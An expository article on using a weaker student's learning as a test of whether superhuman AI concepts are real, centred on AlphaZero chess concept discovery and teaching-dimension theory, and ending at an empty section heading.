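# Using learnability by a weaker student as a test for superhuman AI concepts

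## What the test is and what it is meant to show

A teachability test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has learned an idea that other learners could use. Researchers pick an idea the system seems to rely on, have the system teach it to a weaker learner, and see whether that learner then does better on problems it has not seen before. The weaker learner may be a smaller neural network, an earlier version of the same network, or a person. The test is of most interest when a system outperforms human experts, because it may be using ideas that no expert has and that cannot be checked against a textbook.

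*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from chess. In one position, most players would, as White, capture on h5 with the rook and continue on the kingside. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

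A surprising move of this kind can have several causes. The program searches many continuations, and it may have calculated that the queen move works here without finding anything that applies to other positions. The move may also be a mistake. Or it may reflect a reusable idea, such as when to leave one side of the board and regroup on the other, and a player who learned that idea would do better in positions that look quite different. Studying this one position for longer is unlikely to show which explanation is right. Teaching might, because a one-off calculation would give a learner nothing to use in the next game.

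### Concepts, teachers and students

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". They use "knowledge" to mean information that helps to solve a task, and "unit" to mean that nothing irrelevant is included. A learner can apply a concept to new cases, as someone who has grasped what a beak is can use it to identify birds. A concept is superhuman if an AI system uses it and human experts do not yet have it, so it stops being superhuman once experts learn it. Superior results that come from computing power alone do not count.

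The teacher is the stronger system, whose concept is being tested, and the student is the weaker learner. The lesson is whatever passes between them, such as examples, labels, probabilities or explanations in words. Researchers keep held-out cases out of the lesson and use them only to test the student, who could otherwise pass by remembering the answers.

In a teachability test, a strong model teaches a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses the opposite arrangement, in which the strong model learns from labels supplied by the weak one. Its aim is to measure how much of its ability a strong model will show under a poor supervisor.

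When the student is a neural network, teaching it means training it. A neural network uses a very large number of adjustable weights to turn an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a probability for each legal move. To train it, engineers repeatedly run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. During training they save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Checkpoints make convenient students because a researcher can choose one from before the concept appeared. Schut and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as their student.

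Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. For each position, training brings the student's move probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(m) · log[p(m)/q(m)], where p(m) is the teacher's probability for move m, q(m) is the student's, and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to the queen move, 30% to the rook capture and 10% to a third move, while the student gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.78 (in natural logarithms), and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The teacher's probabilities show the student that the queen move is best and that the capture is a respectable second choice. The formula contains no term for the concept, so the choice of positions determines which concept a round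 of distillation teaches.

### The procedure

With these pieces in place, the generic test has five steps.

1. Choose a candidate concept, collect cases in which the teacher appears to use it, and divide them into lesson cases and held-out cases.
2. Measure the student's baseline, which is its score on the held-out cases before any teaching.
3. Teach the student from the lesson cases.
4. Examine the student on the held-out cases.
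5. Give a comparison lesson of the same length, without the concept, to a second student that matches the first, and examine that student on the same held-out cases.

The test includes a comparison lesson, or control, because almost any instruction from a strong teacher helps a weak student. Suppose a student finds the right move in 20 of 100 held-out positions before the lesson and in 55 after it, while an identical student improves from 20 to 35 after studying the same number of randomly chosen positions. Then 15 points of the first student's 35-point gain came from general improvement, and only 20 came from the concept. The baseline score, measured before the lesson, cancels out when one gain is subtracted from the other, but it is still needed to show that the student had something left to learn.

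Networks are easy to copy, so the same student can in effect take both lessons. A person cannot unlearn the first lesson before taking the second, so researchers compare groups. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) draw two groups at random from one population. One group briefly studies the machine's explanations, the other studies examples on its own, and both then answer new cases. The effect of the explanations is the taught group's mean score minus the self-study group's. Researchers need at least a positive, statistically significant difference to say that the machine has taught anything.

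The test needs two kinds of control to show what caused a student's improvement. Teaching with random positions from the same teacher shows whether the improvement came from the candidate concept or would have come from any good instruction. Having people study the examples on their own shows whether the machine's explanation added anything to what they could have worked out themselves.

The test also needs a definition of a correct answer. If researchers score the student by its agreement with the teacher, a high score means that the student has learned to act like the teacher, whether or not the teacher is good. Scoring against an independent standard, where one exists, gives better evidence.

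### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

The idea of judging a machine's discovery by its effect on a learner goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI. In 1988 he distinguished three grades of machine learning, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates. Learning is weak if the system's predictions improve with more data. It is strong if the system also states its hypotheses in symbolic form, as rules a person could read. It is ultra-strong if presenting those hypotheses to a user also makes the user understand them and perform better than a user who studied only the training data. The original definition therefore already included a self-study control. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that preceded AlphaZero, has reached only the weak grade, as has most of modern machine learning.

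At the time, Michie and Hayes-Michie were working on a project for the US Army Research Institute to extract concepts from domains "so complex that no effective human concepts exist" and then teach them to human experts (*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, 1988). They used chess endings with very few pieces, for which a computer can work out the best play from every position and store it in a database. The database let them check any answer with certainty, which is not possible in most later studies.

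The endgame scholar John Roycroft served as a student in an early version of the test, which he describes in a paper attached to that report. The ending was king and two bishops against king and knight, where a win can take as many as 66 moves. Roycroft first studied it with almost no access to the database, for as long as he found useful, and in spring 1985 played ten positions against it. He won eight and gave up the other two after 70 and 69 moves. The plan then allowed him unlimited access to the database, followed by ten different positions. This design already had a baseline, a lesson and an examination on new cases, but it lacked a control. With a single student who kept practising between the two examinations, it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the database.

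Unlike Michie's test, the modern one does not require a human student or a lesson that puts the concept into words or symbols. Schut and colleagues, for example, taught chess grandmasters with positions and AlphaZero's moves. A system can therefore improve human performance, which Michie required for ultra-strong learning, without stating a hypothesis, which he required for the lower grade of strong learning. This helps when nobody has words for the concept, but a successful student may be unable to describe what it learned.

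### Three claims that a pass might support

Even when a student passes the test, the claims that the concept is sound and that people now understand it each need a separate argument.

The test bears most directly on the claim that a candidate concept is a general pattern rather than an accident of a few cases. Schut and colleagues note that the search for concepts in AlphaZero turned up many candidates that were already known or fitted only a single position. If the student improves on held-out cases, that is evidence against such an accident, but only for the kinds of cases tested. If the held-out cases all come from the same kind of game as the lesson, the pattern may not hold in other kinds.

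A separate claim is that the concept is true, or at least useful, in the world. Roycroft's ending shows that a concept can be general and easy to teach while the belief attached to it is false. In 1851 the chess writers Kling and Horwitz published a defensive set-up for the side with the knight and stated that the bishops cannot win against it. Later books repeated the verdict until 1983, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the ending exhaustively and showed that the bishops do win. For 130 years a student of those books could have learned the set-up, recognised it in new games, declared each one a draw, and received full marks from any examiner who relied on the same books. Yet Roycroft still found the set-up fundamental to his study of the ending, as a landmark for judging how far a win had progressed. Since a concept can be useful even when the belief attached to it is false, it should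 be clear which of the two, truth or usefulness, a test measures.

The remaining claim is that an overseer (a person or a weaker model) could judge whether the stronger system's use of the concept is acceptable. In a 1988 report, Michie and Hayes-Michie already thought it dangerous to automate air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning without representations that both machines and people can interpret. But a student's better performance is weak evidence that the student can oversee the system. Michie and Hayes-Michie also observed that the more complex a skill is, the more of it experts hold intuitively and cannot explain. A grandmaster might learn to find moves like the queen move to c1 and still be unable to tell when the program is misapplying the idea. And if the student was a network, its success is not direct evidence about people.

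Writing the concept down in full is also not enough for people to understand it. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* discusses a computer-generated rule for the chess ending of king and pawn against king and rook, written as a decision tree with 83 nodes. People could inspect every step of the tree, but Michie judged it useless to them as a theory. A chess master then worked with the program to rebuild the rule around eight intermediate concepts, which the master named, and people could read the result.

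King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes similar distinctions for systems that automate research. In King's scheme, independent experiment, observation or proof establishes correctness, and performance across new domains and tasks establishes generality. Controlled studies of human performance provide evidence that an explanation is good, and adversarial tests, audits and incident records provide evidence of safety. A teachability test with human students is one such controlled study. It can also help support a claim of generality, but evidence of correctness and safety must come from other sources.

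### False passes and false failures

The test can wrongly pass a concept or wrongly fail it. In a false pass, the student succeeds even though the concept is not real or the student has learned something else. For example, a student taught the Kling and Horwitz verdict could pass if people who believed the verdict marked the answers, even though it is unsound. A student could also learn the wrong thing if every position in a lesson on regrouping happened to have a blocked centre. The student may learn to pull the queen back whenever the centre is blocked, and will pass if the held-out positions also have blocked centres.

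A student can also improve when the teacher has no concept to teach. An endgame database is only a table of answers, so a person who improves by studying it has come up with the patterns themselves. One of the chess masters whom Michie and Hayes-Michie consulted about a 71-move win wrote that players divide such a win into phases to understand it, but that it is doubtful whether the phases are "really there". The master still expected such patterns to be good enough for teaching, "real or imaginary".

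A false failure occurs when the student fails to learn a real concept. Michie reports an example, again from chess. When the only pieces on the board are a white king, a white rook and a black king, and it is White's turn to move, the rules of chess determine which positions are illegal, so the concept is certainly real. A decision-tree program received 700 labelled examples, each described by six numbers giving the squares of the three pieces. It did no better than the 67% accuracy achieved by always answering "legal". The researchers then gave the same program 15 more attributes, each the difference between two of those numbers, and it classified about 98% of new cases correctly. People who saw the raw numbers found no meaningful pattern in several hours, while a professional data analyst took two days to work out the complete rule.

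The same concept passed or failed depending on the form of the lesson, the skill of the student and the time allowed. A failure is therefore evidence against a concept only to the extent that there is separate reason to think this student could have learned it from this lesson. Students can even perform worse after being taught a sound concept. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that people taught a machine-learned theory did significantly worse than people who had no help when the theory fell outside the "cognitive window", the limits within which human learners can benefit from it.

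## How the test was applied to AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero's concepts have no names, so researchers cannot get a list of them from the program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for candidate concepts mathematically, then used a teachability test to discard most of them. This journal article revises their 2023 preprint and differs from it in some details.

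AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (its policy) and an estimate of the game's result (its value). A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore continuations, visiting the promising ones more often, and then selects a move. Schut and colleagues used both parts to find concepts, but the student in their test used only the network.

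### Finding candidate concepts

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a vector, v, which holds one weight for each activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* provides evidence for this assumption. It reports that simple statistical models can predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. The search would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

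To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, then did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. For each layer they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. In layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, out of a possible 16,384. In layer 23, which produces the move probabilities, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the raw positions were nearly equal (728 and 730), so a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference. The researchers took the extra directions as a sign that these two layers might hold concepts absent from human play, although a higher rank does not show that the extra directions mean anything.

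Schut and colleagues also kept only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart in Elo (the standard chess rating), disagreed about the best move. In the preprint, they sampled 30,000 positions and found 3,974 disagreements. The differences between the two versions must have appeared late in training, when the program was already very strong.

For each position, the search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower or visits less. The method looks for a vector that tells them apart:

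minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and an inferior line, respectively, and T is the length of the lines. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The method looks for the weights with the smallest L1 norm that score the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step. Minimising this norm tends to set most weights to exactly zero, which is how the researchers implemented their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

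Suppose a layer had only three activations, and that after one move they were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) in the inferior one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which correctly ranks the preferred line higher. The weights (1, 0, −1) also rank it higher, with scores of 0.4 and −0.3, but their norm is 2 instead of 1, so the method favours the simpler vector. Taken literally, the formula would favour a vector of zeros even more, since it has the smallest possible norm and makes every score equal. A working version must therefore require some margin between the two lines or rule out the zero vector in another way.

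The researchers reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary. They also added inferior lines that branch off one or more moves later, each of which contributes further inequalities, but the lines from one starting position still supply few inequalities compared with the 16,384 weights in layer 19. Many vectors will satisfy them, and the one the method returns may describe nothing beyond that position, so the researchers used the teachability test to filter out such vectors.

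### From a vector to a lesson

A vector cannot be taught directly, so the researchers looked for positions that illustrate it. They ran AlphaZero's search on each position in a collection and compared the preferred line with an inferior one. If the preferred line scored at least as high on the vector as the inferior line at every step, they called the position a prototype of that concept. They then randomly divided the prototypes into lesson positions and held-out positions.

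Some positions will qualify as prototypes by chance. If each step were a coin toss, a six-step line would satisfy a meaningless vector one time in 64, so about 60 of the 3,974 positions would qualify even though the vector represented no concept. The real rate could well be higher, because consecutive positions in a line resemble each other. The preprint therefore includes control lessons built from random vectors. According to the journal article, showing a student prototypes of a random vector would lead to no improvement.

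The lesson itself is distillation. The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to minimise

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where the sum runs over the lesson positions x, π stands for a network's move probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Most of the pressure falls on moves that the student underrates. In the earlier example, where the teacher gave the queen move 60% and the student gave it 10%, that move alone contributes about 1.08 to the divergence. The rook capture, which the student overrates, takes back about 0.29, leaving the total of 0.78. Because the formula has no term for the concept, any general pattern has to emerge from the adjustments to the student's weights.

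### Choosing the student

An untrained network would make a poor student, because a handful of prototypes cannot teach it chess. A fully trained one would already know the concept. Schut and colleagues looked for a checkpoint between these extremes by measuring how often its first-choice move matched the teacher's:

overlap = (test prototypes on which both networks rank the same move first) / (all test prototypes)

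For the student, they selected the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2, meaning that it agreed with the teacher on fewer than one in five prototypes. This gave the student as much general training as possible within that limit.

The formula used to choose the student also scores it after the lesson, which creates a small statistical problem. A checkpoint chosen for its low score on a set of positions may owe part of that score to bad luck, so almost any further training could raise it. The comparison lesson guards against this because it is given to a second copy of the same student, which starts from the same low score and has the same room to recover.

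### The four comparisons

Schut and colleagues illustrate the results with a student version of AlphaZero taken from 16,000 iterations into its training. They trained the student on either concept positions or random positions, then tested it on both kinds. The random positions came from AlphaZero's own games and also contained meaningful plans, so that the control training material would not simply be of lower quality.

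| Lesson | Examination | What the result helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept prototypes | Held-out prototypes of that concept | Learning of the concept, together with any general improvement |
| Concept prototypes | Random positions | How far the concept lesson improves play elsewhere |
| Random positions | Held-out prototypes of the concept | How far ordinary instruction helps with the concept |
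| Random positions | Random positions | General improvement from ordinary instruction |

Students given the concept lesson did better on the concept's held-out prototypes than students given the random lesson. They also did better on random positions, which is harder to interpret, because the prototypes may simply be good teaching material in general, for instance because they are difficult or because AlphaZero's preference in them is clear.

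The effect specific to a concept is the concept lesson's advantage over the random lesson on held-out prototypes, minus its advantage on random positions. In a hypothetical example where those advantages are 20 and 12 percentage points, only 8 points are specific to the concept. The article presents its results as learning curves and does not report this difference. Its comparisons therefore support the claim that concept lessons teach something transferable more firmly than the claim that each lesson teaches a separate idea.

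In the best-known result, according to the journal article, 50 epochs of training on a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, while an iteration is normally one adjustment of the weights on a batch of positions. The preprint instead gives "10K - 100K epochs" of self-play, and its appendix mentions 5 epochs of training per student where the main text has 50. The journal's unit makes more sense for self-play, which continually produces new games and so has no fixed training set to pass through.

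The figures for the student and for self-play are in different units, so they do not amount to a speed-up of 200 or 5,000 times. The tasks also differ, since the student receives the teacher's answers for one type of position, while a network in self-play has to discover good moves in every type. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of transformer-based chess networks, notes that generating the games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's training, typically hundreds of network evaluations per position. The comparison does show that a student can learn from a few well-chosen positions something that a network learns slowly through self-play.

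### How many candidates survived

Schut and colleagues report that they chose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2 as the student, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". This wording, which is the same in the preprint and the journal, can mean two things.

Read literally, it means that 97.6% of the concepts were removed at the student selection stage, before any teaching took place, because no suitable checkpoint disagreed with the teacher often enough. That is hard to reconcile with how AlphaZero trains. At the start of training the network plays more or less at random, so in a position with 30 legal moves it would match the teacher about 3% of the time. Nearly every concept should therefore have some early checkpoint whose agreement with the teacher is below 0.2, unless the researchers considered only later checkpoints.

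It could also mean that 97.6% of candidates failed the test as a whole because their students did not improve enough. This seems more likely, since the sentence comes at the end of the teachability results and the article later mentions "teachability-based filtering". But the main text does not state how much improvement a concept needed to pass, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. On the literal reading, it would mostly measure how many candidates the network had already mastered early in training.

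On the likelier reading, the surviving candidates may have passed by luck. If every candidate were worthless, a test that wrongly passed 2.5% of them would let through about the same share as the 2.4% that survived here. The random-vector lessons are evidence against the survivors being worthless, but researchers who screen many candidates should still test the survivors again with fresh prototypes, and preferably with fresh students.

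### The novelty filter

A student network can also learn concepts that every strong player knows, so teachability doesn't show whether a concept is superhuman. Schut and colleagues tested this separately by checking whether each remaining concept vector was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

They collected the activations from each set of games and used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a table of numbers, to extract a list of basis vectors. They then reconstructed the concept vector as closely as possible by scaling and adding k vectors from each list. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

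novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are basis vectors from human games, the aᵢ are basis vectors from AlphaZero's games, and βᵢ and γᵢ are the multipliers that give the best fit. If the human vectors leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k the researchers tried. They used the same k for both sets of vectors because AlphaZero's games have the higher rank, and extra vectors would have automatically improved its reconstruction.

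This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The score measures novelty relative to a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to play could look new. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, because the candidate vectors come from positions in its own games and lines from its own search. Its games might therefore reconstruct the vectors better even when the idea is familiar. One could check this by extracting vectors for well-known concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way and counting how many the filter rejects.

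Schut and colleagues describe one surviving concept through two of its prototypes. In one, White's bishop goes to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreats to e3, where a human player would have put it at once. The pawn move weakens Black's king position enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In the other, a quiet queen move to d2 prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers suggest that both plans exploit small weaknesses for long-term ends, but they concede that it is not immediately clear what the positions have in common. The concept's vector was positively connected to the labelled concepts of White's space and recapturing pieces. The concept passed both filters and went on to the grandmasters in the human study while the researchers were still unsure what it was.

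### Related work on open chess engines

AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Several groups have applied parts of it to systems that are open to study.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Poupart kept the contrast between preferred and inferior lines but replaced the separate search for each vector with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features at once. Some features looked meaningful, such as one that responded to threats by a rook. But when a simple classifier used the features to tell preferred lines from inferior ones, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.58. Some features were also overfitted to particular lines and worked more or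 less as look-up tables. Poupart did not train a student, though testing one on held-out prototypes would be a good way to expose such features.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues applied the same vector method to a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six familiar concepts that experts had labelled, then checked whether vectors found in ordinary chess still worked in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and from 85.7% to 74.6% for pawn play in the centre. AlphaZero's student faced no such change, because its training and test sets came from a random split of the same prototypes. The drop in accuracy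 gives some idea of how much a score on such a test can overstate how widely a concept applies.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) contains the most demanding examination. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why one move is better than another by writing a motif, a short program that returns "true" or "false" for any position. They showed the models four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the worse one, then tested the motif on 24 new positions. Eight of these were "nearby negatives", in which play begins with the better move but a later mistake loses the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups of new positions.

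The nearby negatives made a large difference. One motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the good positions from the bad ones well but was also true of the nearby negatives, because the pawn had nothing to do with the advantage. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged only 3.1% when Press and Golubev just asked it for motifs. It reached 29.6% with their own method, which first collects motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones.

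The test of AlphaZero's student included no such cases. Every held-out prototype is a position where the concept applies, so a student that had learned to overuse the concept could still score well. The test on random positions would reveal gross overuse, but not a failure to recognise positions where the concept almost applies but doesn't.

Press and Golubev also ran something close to a teachability test with a very simple student. They gave sets of ten motifs to a linear model, which learned a weight for each motif from 200,000 positions and then chose between continuations it had not seen. The better a set of motifs generalised, the more often the model agreed with Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine at the time. The student is unrelated to the engine used to mark its answers, and anyone can read the ten motifs it was given.

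### Two choices that limit the conclusion

AlphaZero's test measures whether the student agrees with the teacher, so the student would get credit even for copying a mistake. This matters despite AlphaZero's strength because the researchers deliberately selected positions where two strong versions of it disagree. A lead of 75 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 61% in games between the two. The stronger version is probably right more often, but its choice in any one of these positions is less reliable than usual. The researchers could have had an independent engine evaluate the student's new moves, or had the student play out the positions before and after training.

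Counting only first choices also discards information. If the top two moves are almost equally good, a student that ranks them in the opposite order to the teacher gets no credit. The network's first choice is also not always the move that the full program would play after searching. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a Leela network, reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override the network's own look-ahead. The AlphaZero researchers used search to help find their concepts, but they trained and tested the student using the networks' move preferences without search. A student could therefore match the teacher's preferences without learning the plan that search had revealed.

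The other choice was to use an earlier copy of the teacher as the student. This ensures that the student has the capacity to represent the concept, because the same network later did. But a pass is weaker evidence that the concept would be useful to anyone else, because the student shares the teacher's architecture and input format and has already completed part of the same training. The lesson may only have sped up learning that would have happened anyway. Hidden signals may also pass between networks with a common origin, which would raise the student's score even if the concept itself didn't help.

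There is some evidence that chess knowledge can pass between different kinds of network. In initial experiments, *Chessformer* models reached virtually identical strength whether they learned from games played by other transformers or by convolutional networks, an older design that processes the board through small local filters. But this was overall playing strength after training on a large collection of games, and a single concept taught from a few prototypes might transfer less reliably. Researchers could test this directly with Leela Chess Zero by extracting a concept from one of its networks, teaching it to a student with a different design and different initial random weights, and having another engine mark the answers.

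## How many examples a concept takes to teach

AlphaZero's student learned from small sets of prototypes. This would count in favour of the concepts if real patterns take fewer examples to teach than arbitrary sets of cases. Teaching theory, a branch of computer science, can help check whether they do, because it defines exactly how many examples a concept takes. That number depends heavily on what the student expects before the lesson.

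### Teaching sets

In teaching theory, a concept is a rule that labels every example yes or no. A chess concept would label each position by whether the concept applies there. The student starts with a concept class, the set of all concepts the teacher might have in mind, and has to work out which one the teacher means. A concept is consistent with a set of labelled examples if it gives each example the label shown.

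A teaching set for a concept is a set of examples whose labels rule out every other concept in the class. Shinohara and Miyano in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns in 1995, measured the difficulty of teaching by the size of the smallest such set. For a finite class, the definition given by Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, amounts to

TD(c, C) = size of the smallest teaching set for c in C

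TD(C) = the largest TD(c, C) of any concept c in C

where C is the class and TD stands for teaching dimension. The hardest concept therefore determines the figure for the whole class.

A threshold on a row of 1,000 points labels every point up to some cut-off yes and every later point no. If the cut-off falls after point 400, the teacher shows that point 400 is a yes and point 401 is a no, which rules out every other threshold. A cut-off at either end of the row needs only one example, but all the others need two, so the teaching dimension of this class of thresholds is 2. Without a teacher, a student who could ask for the label of any point might need ten questions, halving the remaining range each time.

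Two examples are enough to teach a threshold on a finite row of numbers, but not on the rational numbers. Between any two rationals there is always another, so two examples leave more than one possible threshold between them. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) point out in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* that thresholds on the rationals have no finite teaching sets.

Suppose a class has n + 1 concepts over n points. Each of the first n concepts labels a different point yes and all the others no, and the last, the empty concept, labels every point no. Each of the first n takes one example to teach, the point it labels yes. The empty concept takes all n examples, because any point the teacher leaves out could be the one labeled yes. The teaching dimension of this class is therefore n, although all but one of its concepts take a single example. Similarly, in a chess position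 with 30 legal moves, at most one of which wins, a teacher needs one example to show that a particular move wins and 30 to show that none does.

### Random examples and chosen ones

Most learners have no teacher and must learn from whatever examples they get. The standard measure of how hard a class of concepts is for them to learn is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling those points yes or no, some concept in the class produces that labelling.

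The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single point but no pair, because a threshold never labels an earlier point "no" and a later one "yes". The class of single-point concepts plus the empty concept also has VC dimension 1, because none of its concepts labels two points "yes". The class of all labellings of n points has VC dimension n.

The VC dimension determines roughly how many random examples a student needs to be probably approximately correct, meaning that it very likely makes few errors on new examples from the same source. If a student picks a threshold that fits every example, it can be wrong about more than 1% of points only if no example fell in the 1% of points just above the true cut-off, or none fell in the 1% just below it. With m random examples, the chance of this is at most 2 × 0.99ᵐ, which drops below 5% at m = 368. So 368 random examples are enough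 for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, while two chosen examples identify the threshold exactly.

The two numbers also differ in how accurate the student must be, as the empty concept shows. A student who has seen a few hundred random points, all labelled no, can guess that every point is a no. If one point in 1,000 is a yes, the guess is still right about 99.9% of the time. The student needs the full thousand examples only because the teaching dimension requires an exact answer. A teachability test combines the two approaches. The teacher chooses the examples, but the student only has to do well on held-out cases, so neither number alone predicts how long a lesson the test requires.

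When a concept class contains every labelling of n points, a teacher gains nothing by choosing the examples. The label of one point gives no information about the label of any other, so the teacher has to show all n, and no student can do better than chance on points the teacher leaves out. Teaching anything general therefore requires a student who has already ruled out most of the possible rules.

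### A student who expects a good teacher

The empty concept seems too simple to need n examples. In 2011 Zilles and colleagues proposed a measure that fits this intuition better, the recursive teaching dimension (RTD). It sorts the class into layers:

1. Find the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, and put them in the first layer.
2. Remove them, and find the concepts that are now easiest to teach, given that they only have to be told apart from the concepts that remain.
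3. Repeat until no concepts are left. The RTD is the size of the largest teaching set used along the way.

Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, gives an equivalent formula:

RTD(C) = max over D ⊆ C of [min over c in D of TD(c, D)]

Every subclass D has a concept that is easiest to teach within it, and the RTD is the largest number of examples that this easiest concept needs in any subclass. For example, suppose a class contains the single-point concepts and the empty concept. The single-point concepts form the first layer because each can be taught with one example. Once they are removed, only the empty concept remains, and it needs no examples, so the RTD is 1.

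This works only if the student knows the layers and assumes that the teacher is using them. When the examples fit several concepts, the student picks the one from the latest layer. A student who receives no examples concludes that the concept is empty, because a teacher with a single-point concept in mind would have shown that point, labeled yes. Moran and colleagues compare this reasoning to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

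Thresholds also have an RTD of 1. The two extreme thresholds, all yes and all no, form the first layer, and later layers move inwards from both ends of the row. If the cut-off falls after point 399, the teacher shows that point 400 is a no, and the student infers that it is the first no. Without this convention, the student would still have 400 possible thresholds. But if the teacher picked examples at random, a student using the convention would be confident and usually wrong. This could affect the control in a teachability test. If a human student assumes that the positions in the comparison lesson were chosen to make a point, random positions may mislead them and make the concept lesson look better than it is.

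| Concept class (n is at least 2) | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a row of n points | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| n single-point concepts and the empty one | 1 | n | 1 |
| Every labelling of n points | n | n | n |

In all three classes the RTD equals the VC dimension. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, established the first links between the two. Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the RTD is always at most a constant multiple of the VC dimension. If it is, then exact teaching with a cooperative student is never much harder than approximate learning from random examples.

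The constant would have to be greater than 1. Moran and colleagues credit Kuhlmann with classes whose RTD is one and a half times their VC dimension. Simon cites a class where the ratio is at least 5/3.

The RTD of any finite class is at most log₂|C|, where |C| is the number of concepts in it. Choosing a point on which the concepts disagree, and keeping only those that give it the less common label, removes at least half of them. Repeating this leaves a single concept after at most log₂|C| examples, and those examples are its teaching set. The same argument works for every subclass.

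This bound grows with the size of the class even when the VC dimension, d, stays small. Moran and colleagues reduced the dependence on size to a factor of log log|C|, multiplied by d·2ᵈ. Chen, Cheng and Tang removed that factor in 2016, leaving a bound proportional to d·2ᵈ. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the best bound so far, which is proportional to d². Ignoring constants, a VC dimension of 10 gives 10,240 under the 2016 bound and 100 under the 2017 bound.

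All these general bounds rely on a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the batch of labelled examples that rules out the most concepts. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) shows that this method can do badly when the batches are small. For one class of rectangles with VC dimension at most 4, choosing one example at a time produces a lesson whose length grows with log|C|, even though some concepts in the class have short teaching sets. The greedy method can end on any concept in the class, so this result does not apply directly to teaching a particular one. But it suggests that researchers should not build a lesson by ranking positions on how informative each is alone, because the best examples may be informative only in combination.

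### When the teacher must use the examples at hand

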